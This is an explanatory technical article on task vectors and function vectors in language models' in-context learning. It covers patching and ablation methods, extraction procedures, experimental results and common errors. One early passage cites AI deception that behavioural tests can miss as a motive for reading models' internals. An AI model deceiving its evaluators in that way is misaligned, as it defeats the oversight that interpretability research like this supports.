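# Task vectors in in-context learning: whether they represent the task or carry it out, and how to extract and test them

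## In-context learning, task vectors and what they might hold

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). Given the text "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a capable model continues with "Yellow". The model has to infer from the two examples that the task is to name a colour, and then apply it to a new word.

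A task vector is a list of numbers that can take the place of those examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested seven open models (GPT-J and several LLaMA and Pythia models) with 2.8 to 30 billion weights on 18 simple tasks. They copied a single vector from the model's internal activity while it processed a prompt with examples, then inserted that vector while the model processed a prompt such as "Corn →" with no examples. The models kept around 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with the examples. With neither examples nor vector, they reached 10 to 20 per cent.

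A task vector may identify the task, as the word "colour" would. But it could have the same effect by triggering a procedure in later parts of the model, by carrying out part of that procedure, or by serving as a single blended example.

Whether a task vector represents the task or carries it out matters to anyone who hopes to learn what a model is trying to do by examining its internals. This hope rests on the worry that tests of behaviour alone can miss deception, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. An observer could read the task from a vector that identifies it, but a vector that merely starts a procedure might change everything the model does without containing a description of it.

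### From prompt to answer

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens, each a word, part of a word or a symbol. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the processing that follows as a long series of additions.

The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Meta, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers for each token. The vector that a model holds for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. A layer does not overwrite the hidden state; it adds something to it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. In symbols, for a layer ℓ with J attention heads,

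h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + a_ℓ1 + a_ℓ2 + … + a_ℓJ

where h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, each a is the output of one attention head and m is the output of the layer's MLP.

An attention head moves information between tokens. For the current token, it assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It then multiplies each of those tokens' hidden states by a matrix fixed in training and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. The weights determine which tokens the head copies from, and the matrix separately determines what it copies. GPT-J has 448 attention heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers, and the largest Llama 2 model has 5,120.

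An MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) processes each token separately. Ferrando and colleagues describe an influential view of the MLP as a memory, in which one set of learned patterns responds to what is in the hidden state and a matching set determines what to add to it. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers from other fields, MLPs hold about two-thirds of a model's weights.

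After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The last arrow in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" enters the stack as the vector for an arrow, which contains no information about corn or colours. Attention heads must have brought any such information in its later hidden state from earlier tokens. The model also makes its prediction from this one position. Researchers therefore look for the task at the final arrow rather than at, say, "Lime".

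Each input-output pair in such a prompt is a demonstration, and the last input is the query. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model GPT-3, established the terms few-shot for a prompt with several demonstrations (typically 10 to 100 in that work), one-shot for a prompt with one, and zero-shot for a prompt with none. GPT-3's zero-shot prompts did include a written instruction, though, and with it the model scored 81.5 on the reading test CoQA, close to its 85.0 with demonstrations. Experiments on task vectors usually omit the instruction too, so a zero-shot prompt might be just "Corn →", which doesn't indicate whether a colour, a plural or a French word should follow.

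Much of the jump from 10 or 20 per cent may therefore come from specifying a task the model can already do. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found evidence for this in six models of 7 to 9 billion weights. The better a model did on a task without any vector, the better the vector worked, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87.

### Patching and ablation

An activation is any intermediate value that a model computes during a run, such as a hidden state or the output of one attention head. Researchers change activations in two basic ways.

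Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation saved from another. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that explains such techniques to non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, overwriting the activation at one layer and one token with the value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched activation carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the output. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information was elsewhere.

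Activation patching traces what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts matters a great deal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that if the target prompt is about the Colosseum, a patch from "The Louvre is in" traces how the model handles the landmark, whereas a patch from the same Colosseum sentence in Italian traces how it handles the language. The two prompts should differ in only one respect, but in the basic task-vector experiment they differ in several. The source prompt has demonstrations and the target prompt has none, so they differ in task, layout, example words and the range of answers shown. The patch could carry any of these. Some researchers add the vector to the existing hidden state instead of overwriting it, which leaves the same ambiguity.

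Ablation removes a component's contribution, most simply by setting its output to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda think it is slightly more principled to replace the output with its average over a dataset, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Later layers may depend on a head's output even if it hardly varies, and zeroing it would then do damage that has little to do with the task being studied.

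### The other task vectors

The name "task vector" has a second meaning, and the two are easy to confuse. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, coined the term for a direction in weight space. They trained a model further on some task and subtracted the old weights from the new:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

θ_pre is the weights before the extra training and θ_ft is the weights after it. The resulting vector has one entry for every weight in the model, which means billions of entries for a large model, and adding it makes a lasting change to the model. The vector can also be subtracted. Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting vector from the original weights, and cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent.

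A task vector from in-context learning has a few thousand entries, is computed from a single pass through the model (or averaged over several), and does not change the weights. Hendel and colleagues borrowed the name from the earlier usage because the motivation was similar. Even within in-context learning, the term refers to several kinds of object, and *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) attributes some of the contradictory results in the literature to these varying definitions.

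### Four things the vector might hold

The simplest idea is that the vector represents the task in the abstract, such as "colour of", regardless of the prompt's wording, language or layout. Hendel and colleagues lean this way when they describe the vector as representing the rule behind the demonstrations. If they are right, open-ended and multiple-choice prompts about antonyms should yield the same vector. This fails for function vectors, an important kind of task vector made by summing the average outputs of a few attention heads chosen for their effect on the answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same relation from both kinds of prompt, using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The vectors were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

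The vector may trigger a procedure stored elsewhere in the model. A computer program can pass around a reference to a function, a short address that contains none of the function's instructions, and whatever receives the address can run the function. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, proposed that function vectors work in a similar but rudimentary way, and that later layers do the task. Their main evidence is that in models with 6 to 70 billion weights, adding the vector at early or middle layers made the model do the task, while adding it at late layers mostly failed. This fits a trigger, which has to arrive before the procedure runs. A vector that simply pushed the output towards the right words should not need so many layers after it.

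A third possibility is that the vector is part of the execution, the computation that turns the query into the answer. This is plausible because whatever an experimenter adds to the final token's hidden state stays in the running sum and so, apart from some rescaling, contributes directly to the scores of the output words. A vector that raised the scores of all colour words would complete much of the task, and the model would only have to select yellow for corn.

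Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, give this view some support. They trained task vectors directly instead of copying them from a run, and in Llama 3.1 8B the trained vectors still had some effect even at late layers. The failure that Todd and colleagues saw at late layers may therefore be partly due to how they obtained their vectors. Yang and colleagues also found that the layers after the insertion point process the vector largely linearly. These layers rotate a vector inserted early towards the words relevant to the task, and mostly just rescale one inserted late. If this is the procedure that the vector triggers, it is a fairly simple one, and it becomes hard to distinguish starting the execution from being an early stage of it.

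Finally, the vector might be a distilled example. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that it is a weighted blend of the demonstrations and that the model uses it as if the prompt contained one demonstration. This would explain the success on easy tasks, where one example is often enough. It also predicts failure on a task that swaps the case of letters, so that "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b", because one blended pair cannot convey both directions. Llama-7B did this task perfectly from ten demonstrations, but with a task vector in their place it tended to produce the right letter and get the case right only about half the time. This counts against the identity view, since a label meaning "swap the case" would have been enough for a model that can do the swap.

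All four accounts predict the original finding that inserting the vector restores most of the accuracy, so telling them apart requires changing something in the experiment.

| What changes, or how one looks | Abstract identity | Trigger | Part of the execution | Distilled example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt's format | Same vector, works in every format | Vectors may differ but start the same procedure | Answers keep the form of the source prompts | Works best in the demonstrations' own format |
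| The query | Same vector works | Same vector works, and later layers handle the query | A fixed vector supplies only what all queries share | Same vector works about as well as one demonstration |
| Reading the vector as words | Words for the task, such as "colour" | Possibly nothing readable | Likely answers, such as "red" or "yellow" | A mixture of example inputs and outputs |
| The task needs many distinct pairs | No difficulty if the model knows the task | No difficulty if later layers hold the procedure | Fails where queries need opposite pushes | Fails |

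These predictions are looser than they look in a table. For example, Hendel and colleagues took their vectors from prompts that ended in an unrelated dummy query such as "Plum", and the vectors still worked on "Corn". This rules out a vector that already contains the answer for corn, but not much else. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) argues more generally that earlier work on task and function vectors does not, by itself, distinguish a fixed direction for the task from an operation that depends on the input.

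Reading the vector as words also gives unclear results. The usual method, vocabulary projection, passes a hidden state or a vector through the model's output layer to see which words score highest. For the task of naming a country's capital, the top ten words that Hendel and colleagues got from LLaMA 13B included "capital", which fits the identity view, but also "Paris", "Madrid" and "London", which are answers. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode the task's possible outputs, but that a vector with only this information does not make the model perform the task. Nadaf found vectors that steered models with over 90 per cent accuracy but projected to an incoherent jumble. A trigger might produce such a jumble, but so would any content stored in a form that the output layer is not suited to read.

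The four are also compatible with one another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, showed in Gemma 2 2B that the function vector from a prompt with several demonstrations is close to a weighted sum of vectors from the individual demonstrations. The average cosine similarity between the real and reconstructed vectors was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. This partly supports the idea that the vector is a distilled example. But each vector in the sum was already the output of the function-vector heads when the final token could attend to just one demonstration and the query. Each could therefore be a small trigger, and their sum a larger trigger assembled from examples, so knowing how the model builds the vector doesn't settle what the vector then does.

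### Decodable, sufficient, necessary

Experiments on task vectors produce three kinds of evidence, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating one as another.

Information is decodable if an observer can extract it from an activation, either by vocabulary projection or by training a small classifier, called a probe. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in language models, from parts of speech to sentence length. Barez and colleagues warn that the presence of information needs careful interpretation. The model may not use it. For example, if a probe can decode "antonym" from a hidden state, then antonym prompts leave a distinctive trace there, but that trace could be a by-product.

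An activation is sufficient for a behaviour if inserting it causes that behaviour. The original task-vector experiments tested this, and it is a stronger result than decoding because it involves an intervention. But the vector is sufficient only when the rest of the model is intact. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a late-layer activation already reflects everything earlier layers computed in the source run, so a successful patch can hide a long chain of components that had to work first.

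An activation or component is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to explain why a sufficient component need not be necessary. In the first, the output requires both A and B. Restoring A alone in a run where both are corrupted doesn't restore the output, but corrupting A alone in a clean run stops it, so A is necessary but not sufficient. In the second, either component is enough by itself. Restoring A brings the output back, but corrupting A alone makes no difference because B still produces the output, so A is sufficient but not necessary.

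Real models contain both patterns. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied skills such as arithmetic and programming in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion weights. Zeroing as few as five attention heads cut performance on the target skill by up to 60 per cent. But the model also did poorly when the important heads were kept and most of the others were zeroed, so those heads were necessary but far from sufficient. Backup heads, which become active when the usual ones fail, produce the opposite pattern. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backups restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. An ablation there would show less than a third of the original component's normal contribution, and a careless reader might conclude that the component hardly mattered.

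There is evidence on both sides for function vectors. Wang and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that in-context learning collapses when researchers erase the heads' activations, and that inserting the heads' combined output can make the model predict something in the task's output space. The second finding is weaker than it may sound, because a prediction in the output space could be any capital city, and a test of execution has to check for the right one.

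Whether an answer can be decoded from a model's hidden states also doesn't always match whether adding a function vector produces it. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, for 72 combinations. In ten of them, adding a function vector produced correct answers, but vocabulary projection of the model's ordinary zero-shot hidden states failed to find the answer at any layer. More flexible probes recovered it in five of those ten. In only three combinations did the projection find the answer when the vector failed. The projections used runs without the vector, so they are evidence about what the model had available before the intervention, not about what the vector itself encodes.

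Opiełka and colleagues drew the distinction most relevant to the four candidates. In addition to function vectors, they built concept vectors from attention heads that represent a relation similarly across formats and languages. Concept vectors come much closer to an abstract identity than function vectors do. But they increased the probability of the right answer mainly when the prompt already contained examples of the relation, and had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts.

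## Extracting a task vector from a hidden state

Hendel and colleagues take their task vector from a single hidden state, at the final arrow in an intermediate layer. The procedure borrows an idea from machine learning theory, in which a conventional algorithm uses examples to set the parameters of a function, such as the slope and intercept of a line, and then applies the function to new inputs without going back to the examples. In-context learning need not work this way, because the model can attend to the demonstrations at every layer. It could find the demonstration most like the query and adapt that demonstration's answer without forming a general rule.

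Hendel and colleagues proposed that the model does form one, and wrote the proposal as

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

T is the model, S the demonstrations and x the query. The learning step A turns the demonstrations into a vector θ, and the rule application f produces the answer from x and θ alone. In a single pass through the model, the first L layers compute θ at the final arrow and the remaining layers apply it.

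An ordinary run doesn't keep these steps apart. In the first L layers the arrow can draw on the query, so its hidden state may already contain something about corn, or even the answer. In the later layers the arrow can draw on the demonstrations, so it may not need θ. The procedure closes both routes:

1. Write a prompt with demonstrations and an unrelated dummy query: "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
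2. Run the model and save the final arrow's hidden state after layer L. This is θ.
3. Run the model again on the real query alone, "Corn →".
4. When this run reaches layer L, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with θ. Let the remaining layers finish and take the most probable next token as the answer.
5. Do this for each candidate L on held-out queries, keep the layer with the highest accuracy, and measure the final result on other queries.

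Step 4 erases any information about corn stored at the arrow, so the later layers must retrieve it again from the word itself. The choice of final symbol in the second prompt also doesn't matter, since θ replaces it.

Hendel and colleagues also tried to keep the query out of θ by stopping the arrow from attending to it. This worked poorly, possibly because the model never otherwise processes an arrow with nothing before it. With a dummy query, θ may contain traces of that query, in this case plum. Averaging over many prompts dilutes such traces. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), for example, each task vector is the mean over 100 prompts with 60 demonstrations apiece. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had LLaMA-7B name the religion associated with a person, and averaging raised accuracy from 49 per cent with a vector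 from one prompt to 71 per cent.

The best L tends to be in the middle of the model. In earlier layers, the attention heads have not yet brought enough information to the arrow. In much later layers, the hidden state already leans towards an answer for plum, and few layers remain to look up the answer for corn. Hendel and colleagues found a peak at a similar intermediate layer in models of every size they tested. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025) found a peak near layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, averaged over 1,000 varied tasks, although the curve was roughly flat for editing and description tasks.

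### How much of the accuracy survives

The vectors preserved 80 to 90 per cent of in-context accuracy on average across 18 tasks, all with one-token answers. The tasks fall into four groups: operations on letters and lists, translation, grammar and factual knowledge. The share preserved varies widely between tasks, as these scores for LLaMA 7B show.

| Task | Query alone | Query with vector | Query with demonstrations |
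|---|---|---|---|
| First item of a list | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Next letter | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Previous letter | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Lowercase to uppercase | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Country to capital | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Spanish to English | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

Taking the first item of a list is close to what the model does anyway, so the vector had little to restore. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) sensibly counts a vector as successful only if it beats the zero-shot score and comes close to in-context accuracy. On converting to uppercase, the vector beats the zero-shot score but falls well short of in-context accuracy. The losses depend on the combination of model and task, however, since the smallest model, Pythia 2.8B, converted to uppercase perfectly with the vector but scored only 0.26 on English to Spanish, against 0.76 with demonstrations.

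The letter tasks are the most informative about what θ contains. "Next letter" and "previous letter" have the same inputs and the same possible outputs, so a vector that only made the model output a letter could not work for both tasks. In LLaMA 7B, the two vectors did about as well as demonstrations or better. The vector must therefore specify something about the relation between input and output, which the later layers must combine with the query. This is consistent with θ being either an abstract identity for the task or a trigger for a procedure such as "next letter".

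Later work makes the general result look less secure. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested the method on 11 tasks and a much wider range of models, with about 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Even with the best layer chosen for each combination of model and task, only 35 per cent of combinations reached 90 per cent of the accuracy from five demonstrations, and 69 per cent reached half of it. The 35 per cent figure doesn't contradict Hendel and colleagues, since their average of 85 per cent is compatible with many tasks falling below 90. But nearly a third of combinations failed to reach even half, which suggests that the original models and tasks were favourable. The method worked decently on all seven models with at least 13 billion weights. It tended to do worse on models with further training after the initial pretraining, such as training to follow instructions.

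### Clusters and conflicts

If θ represents the task, it should hardly change when the demonstrations change. Hendel and colleagues checked this in LLaMA 7B by extracting 50 vectors per task, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions and tends to keep neighbours together. Each task's vectors formed their own cluster. t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, but they also compared the distances directly and found that vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks.

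A vector that encoded the task abstractly would show this stability, but so could other kinds of vector. Every prompt used the same arrow format, and most of the tasks differ in vocabulary as well as in rule. For example, one task maps French words to English words, and another maps countries to cities. A vector that recorded only the kind of word to produce would therefore cluster just as neatly.

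In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that in Gemma 3 27B, vectors for giving one antonym formed a separate cluster from vectors for giving three antonyms, and from vectors for prompts in which an antonym was the first of several different answers. The clusters were close together, but vectors that only labelled the task as "antonym" would not have differed at all. Some of the difference may come from the extra words in the longer prompts.

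In their other test, Hendel and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing demonstrations of one task and overwrote the arrow's hidden state with a vector for a conflicting task. For example, if the demonstrations showed the next letter and the vector came from uppercase conversion, the model would answer the query "a" with "b" if it followed the demonstrations and "A" if it followed the vector.

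| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no vector | Accuracy on the vector's task, after insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly performed the vector's task instead of the one in the demonstrations. This is good evidence that the model has finished working out the task at the arrow by layer L and doesn't use the demonstrations after that. The main experiment couldn't test whether later layers use the demonstrations, because its second prompt had none.

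The experiment is weaker evidence about what the vector contains. Inserting the vector adds information about the new task, but it also overwrites the arrow token's information about the old one. For lists, that loss alone might account for much of the effect. LLaMA 7B gives the first item 87 per cent of the time when it has no demonstrations, so a model that had lost the information about the old task might do the same. A run with an irrelevant vector would have settled this, but Hendel and colleagues don't report one. Loss of information can't explain the uppercase result, because every model they tested scored zero or close to it on that task without demonstrations. But that result still doesn't show what the vector contains, since a task identity, a trigger or a blended example would each be enough to turn "a" into "A".

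### Which token to take it from

The model also has information about the task at tokens other than the final arrow. Li and colleagues examined these other tokens in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and repeated the main tests in three Qwen3 models. Their prompts put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer, so the same few formatting tokens recur in every task.

For each of these tokens, they tested whether a linear classifier could tell from the hidden state which of 14 tasks the prompt contained, and whether patching the hidden state into the same token of a zero-shot prompt restored the task. The classifier succeeded almost perfectly at all the formatting tokens once the prompt had included a full example. It also did well on nine list tasks that shared a vocabulary, such as choosing the first word or reversing the order, so it was not relying only on subject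 matter. Patching, however, worked almost only at the colon right before the answer. The exceptions were mostly tasks in which the answer could begin with the same token as the input.

Li and colleagues call the vector at the colon a just-in-time representation. The model has information that identifies the task throughout the prompt, but until an answer is due, it doesn't build a vector that can make another run do the task. The vectors at the colon improved as the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 32, at about the same rate as ordinary in-context accuracy. Two tasks were exceptions in all the Gemma models. When the task was to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words, vectors from 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of the accuracy that the demonstrations themselves gave.

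This seems to count against the idea that a task vector only identifies the task, because many tokens carry the task's identity and they should then have worked too. But two further tests by Li and colleagues make the evidence less clear. A classifier trained only on the other formatting tokens could still identify tasks at the colon before the answer, perfectly for tasks with one answer and about 75 to 80 per cent of the time for operations on whole lists. So the vector there contains the same identifying information, along with whatever else makes it work. Inserting the hidden state from the colon after "Q" at the colon before the answer also partly restored some tasks, so some of the failures were due to where the vector was inserted rather than what it contained.

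Where a task vector works also depends partly on how it was extracted. Yang and colleagues report that their directly trained vectors work at arbitrary positions, so a model can respond to a suitable vector at tokens where it doesn't normally form one. Position remains critical for copied hidden states. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) replaced a single token's state, at either the end of the last demonstration or the start of the query, and got no transfer at any of the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B.

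The vector before the answer may cover only part of the answer. Li and colleagues wrote prompts in which one line required several different tasks, so that "upper, Greece, artists" should give "lower, Athens, artistes". A vector from the colon restored the antonym, but its effect then faded. It often lasted for the full answer when the tasks were more uniform, such as some that applied one operation to a whole list. The model seems to handle the later parts at later positions. When they took hidden states from the commas before the later answers and patched them into the matching commas of a zero-shot run, accuracy on the next answer rose to 20–46 per cent, depending on the model. Inserting the colon's vector at those commas gave less than 1 per cent.

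Tikhonov and colleagues saw something similar when Llama-3-8B converted descriptions of cars into JSON, a structured data format. The arrow's hidden state did not help at all. The first hidden state that helped came from the opening bracket and quotation mark, just before the first field's name. An experimenter who tested only the arrow would have concluded that the task had no vector.

### Vectors at each demonstration

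The information at the final token has to come from the demonstrations, and Zheng and colleagues looked for it at earlier tokens. In "China is Beijing. Japan is Tokyo. Germany is", they call the hidden state at the final "is" the global task vector, and the hidden state at each demonstration's answer, such as "Tokyo", a local task vector. To test the local vectors, they inserted them into a prompt that had different demonstrations with random answers, overwriting the hidden states at those answers with ones from a prompt whose answers were correct.

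In LLaMA-7B, on the capitals task, local vectors worked best in layers 6 to 10 and the global vector in layers 12 to 15. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the local vectors merge into the global one between these two ranges. Erasing the answer tokens partly supports this. On capitals, accuracy held up until every answer token was erased, as one would expect if each carried much the same information about the task.

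They found no such merger in categorisation tasks, where the rule is arbitrary and no single demonstration reveals it. One task labels a random string 1 if it has more than five characters and 0 otherwise. Accuracy fell with each answer token they erased. LLaMA-7B scored 80 per cent with demonstrations and 65 per cent with local vectors, but only 55 per cent with the global vector, or 56 with averaging. Guessing between the two labels would score 50 per cent.

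The setup of this comparison favours the local vectors, though. Zheng and colleagues inserted them into a prompt that still had its demonstrations, whose answers were zeros and ones, but inserted the global vector into a prompt with only the query. When the global vector failed, the model often produced something other than 0 or 1, so part of the local vectors' advantage could come from the demonstrations showing which answers were allowed. The pattern also has exceptions. On a task that compares two coordinates, Vicuna-7B reached 80 per cent accuracy with an averaged global vector, compared with 57 per cent with eight real demonstrations.

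The local vectors are partly specific to each demonstration. Replacing them all with their average reduced accuracy on capitals from 80 per cent to zero, which would be surprising if each were a copy of the same abstract rule. Zheng and colleagues argue that the vectors become more abstract in later layers. They found that removing information about string length from the answer tokens did serious damage in early layers but very little from about layer 13. Another explanation is that the necessary information had already reached the final token by layer 13, so changing the answer tokens after that would have little effect.

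### Common errors

The procedure takes only a few lines of code, and most of the ways to get it wrong still produce a plausible number.

- If the source prompt contains the real query, the hidden state can carry the answer itself. Accuracy then looks excellent, but it collapses when the experimenter uses the same vector for other queries.
- The code may save or overwrite the wrong token. Tokenizers split words of the same length into different numbers of tokens, so a position counted from the start of the prompt drifts from one example to the next. The usual symptom is accuracy near the zero-shot baseline at every layer, even though a classifier can identify the task. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by adding a special character to force equal token counts, then deleting its token. For the final arrow, it is enough to count from the end.
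- Layer numbers can be off by one, because some software stores the starting vectors as layer 0 and some starts counting at the first layer's output. The result may be only a slightly lower peak, which is easy to miss. A quick check is to save a hidden state and patch it back into the same run at the same place. The output should not change.
- A layer borrowed from another model can make a good vector look useless. Da Silva and colleagues found that the best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and that average accuracy over all layers was often low where the peak was high. Choosing the layer on the test queries causes the opposite error: the best of 32 noisy scores will be too high.
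- A lenient scoring rule can count an answer of the right kind as a right answer. Tikhonov and colleagues had a language model grade outputs separately for format and correctness, and task vectors consistently scored higher on format. A vector may get the model to name one of the permitted categories without helping it choose between them.

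## Building a task vector from attention heads

A hidden state copied from the final arrow contains whatever the model has gathered there, including traces of the query and the prompt's layout. Todd and colleagues looked for a cleaner vector in the attention heads that bring information to the arrow. They measured how much each head helps the model find the right answer, then added the outputs of the few heads that help most to get the function vector.

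### Measuring the effect of one head

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the cause is a set of good demonstrations, the effect is a higher probability for the right answer, and the intermediate step is one attention head's output.

1. Run the model on good prompts for task t and average each head's output at the last token. For head j in layer ℓ, this gives ā_ℓj(t) = the mean of a_ℓj(p) over the good prompts p. Todd and colleagues used 100 prompts per task, each with ten demonstrations, and analysed only prompts that the model answered correctly.
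2. Write prompts with shuffled answers, such as "France → Tokyo, Japan → Cairo, Egypt → Paris, Peru →". Record the probability of the right answer, "Lima".
3. Run each shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1. The change in probability is the head's causal indirect effect: CIE_ℓj(p̃) = P(y | p̃, a_ℓj := ā_ℓj(t)) − P(y | p̃), where p̃ is the shuffled prompt and y the right answer.
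4. Average this over the shuffled prompts for each task (25 in the original work) and then over all tasks. The result is the head's average indirect effect, or AIE.
5. Keep the heads with the highest AIE as a set A, and sum their average outputs for the task: v_t = Σ ā_ℓj(t), over the heads in A.

A shuffled prompt has the same layout and range of answers as a good one and lacks only the correct pairing of inputs with answers. The prompt already shows that the answers are cities, so a head that raises the probability of "Lima" must be adding something about the relation between countries and capitals.

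Here is an invented example with three heads and two tasks. Before patching, the model assigns a probability of 0.10 to "Lima" in the Peru prompt and 0.20 to the right answer in a second capitals prompt.

| Head | Peru prompt, after patching | Second prompt, after patching | Mean effect on capitals | Mean effect on antonyms | AIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.24 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
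| B | 0.11 | 0.21 | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.015 | +0.005 | −0.005 |

An experimenter keeping two heads would choose A and B. If their average outputs on good capitals prompts were (1.0, 0.5) and (0.2, −0.1), the function vector for capitals would be the sum, (1.2, 0.4). The vector for antonyms would be the sum of the same two heads' average outputs on antonym prompts.

The most influential head in GPT-J had an AIE of only about 0.053, averaged over 18 tasks, and the most influential in Llama 2 70B only about 0.037. For most tasks in GPT-J, the benefit of adding more heads began to level off at around ten of the model's 448. Todd and colleagues therefore used ten for GPT-J and scaled the number up roughly in proportion for larger models: 20 for Llama 2 7B, 50 for Llama 2 13B and GPT-NeoX, and 100 for Llama 2 70B. The chosen heads in GPT-J are mainly in the early-middle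 layers, and from the last token they attend mostly to the demonstrations' answers.

These heads are in different layers, but the experimenter adds the sum of their average outputs at one layer. This is possible because every head adds its output to the same residual stream. Adding each average at its own head's layer worked about as well on most of the tasks Todd and colleagues compared.

The ranking can miss heads that matter. It patches one head at a time, whereas a later method ablates random groups. It also averages over tasks, which hides heads that serve an unusual one. In off-by-one addition, where the demonstrations look like "1+1=3, 2+2=5", *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found a group of heads that adds the extra one at the equals sign. Each head contributes a different piece, and none is a function-vector head. The ranking also leaves out heads that systematically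 oppose the correct prediction. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) identified such heads, which respond to the demonstrations' answers, in three Pythia models and two families of rules.

### How much of the task the vector restores

Todd and colleagues focused on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tense and plurals. They added the vector about a third of the way through each model (layer 9 in GPT-J). The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

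| Model | Shuffled prompt | With function vector | Zero-shot prompt | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures are shares of the queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, because Todd and colleagues scored only those. Scoring every query in GPT-J gave similar results. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1 per cent in GPT-J and 74.2 per cent in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vector hardly improved accuracy on a few tasks, including synonyms, sentiment and naming an athlete's sport.

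The vector did better on shuffled prompts than on zero-shot ones in all three models. A likely reason is that a shuffled prompt already shows the model what kind of answer to give, so the vector has less to supply.

Todd and colleagues also averaged the whole hidden state at the last token and added that to GPT-J at layer 9. Accuracy on zero-shot prompts was 9.5 per cent, against 57.5 for the function vector. This gap probably overstates how much selecting heads helps by removing unhelpful material. On antonyms, the average hidden state gave 24.3 per cent accuracy when they added it at layer 12, so layer 9 may have been a poor choice. They also added it to the existing hidden state, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrote that state and searched for the best layer.

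### Other templates and ordinary sentences

A vector that works only in the "Q:" and "A:" format of its source prompts might have captured the format as much as the task. Todd and colleagues therefore tried their GPT-J vectors in 20 other templates, such as "input: … output: …" and "x: … f(x): …". Average zero-shot accuracy over the six tasks was 40.0 per cent with the vector (with a standard deviation of almost 17 points) and 6.2 per cent without it.

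They also tested the vectors in ordinary sentences. Given 'The word "limitless", means', GPT-J normally continues "without limits", but with the antonym vector it continued "finite". Over many words, the vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 1.5 to 55.2 per cent. The vector even produced an antonym when the prompt was for a synonym: after "The word erroneous can be understood as a synonym for", the model wrote "correct". Success depended on the sentence. The past-tense vector worked 67.2 per cent of the time after 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' but only 16.1 per cent of the time after "When I think of x, I usually".

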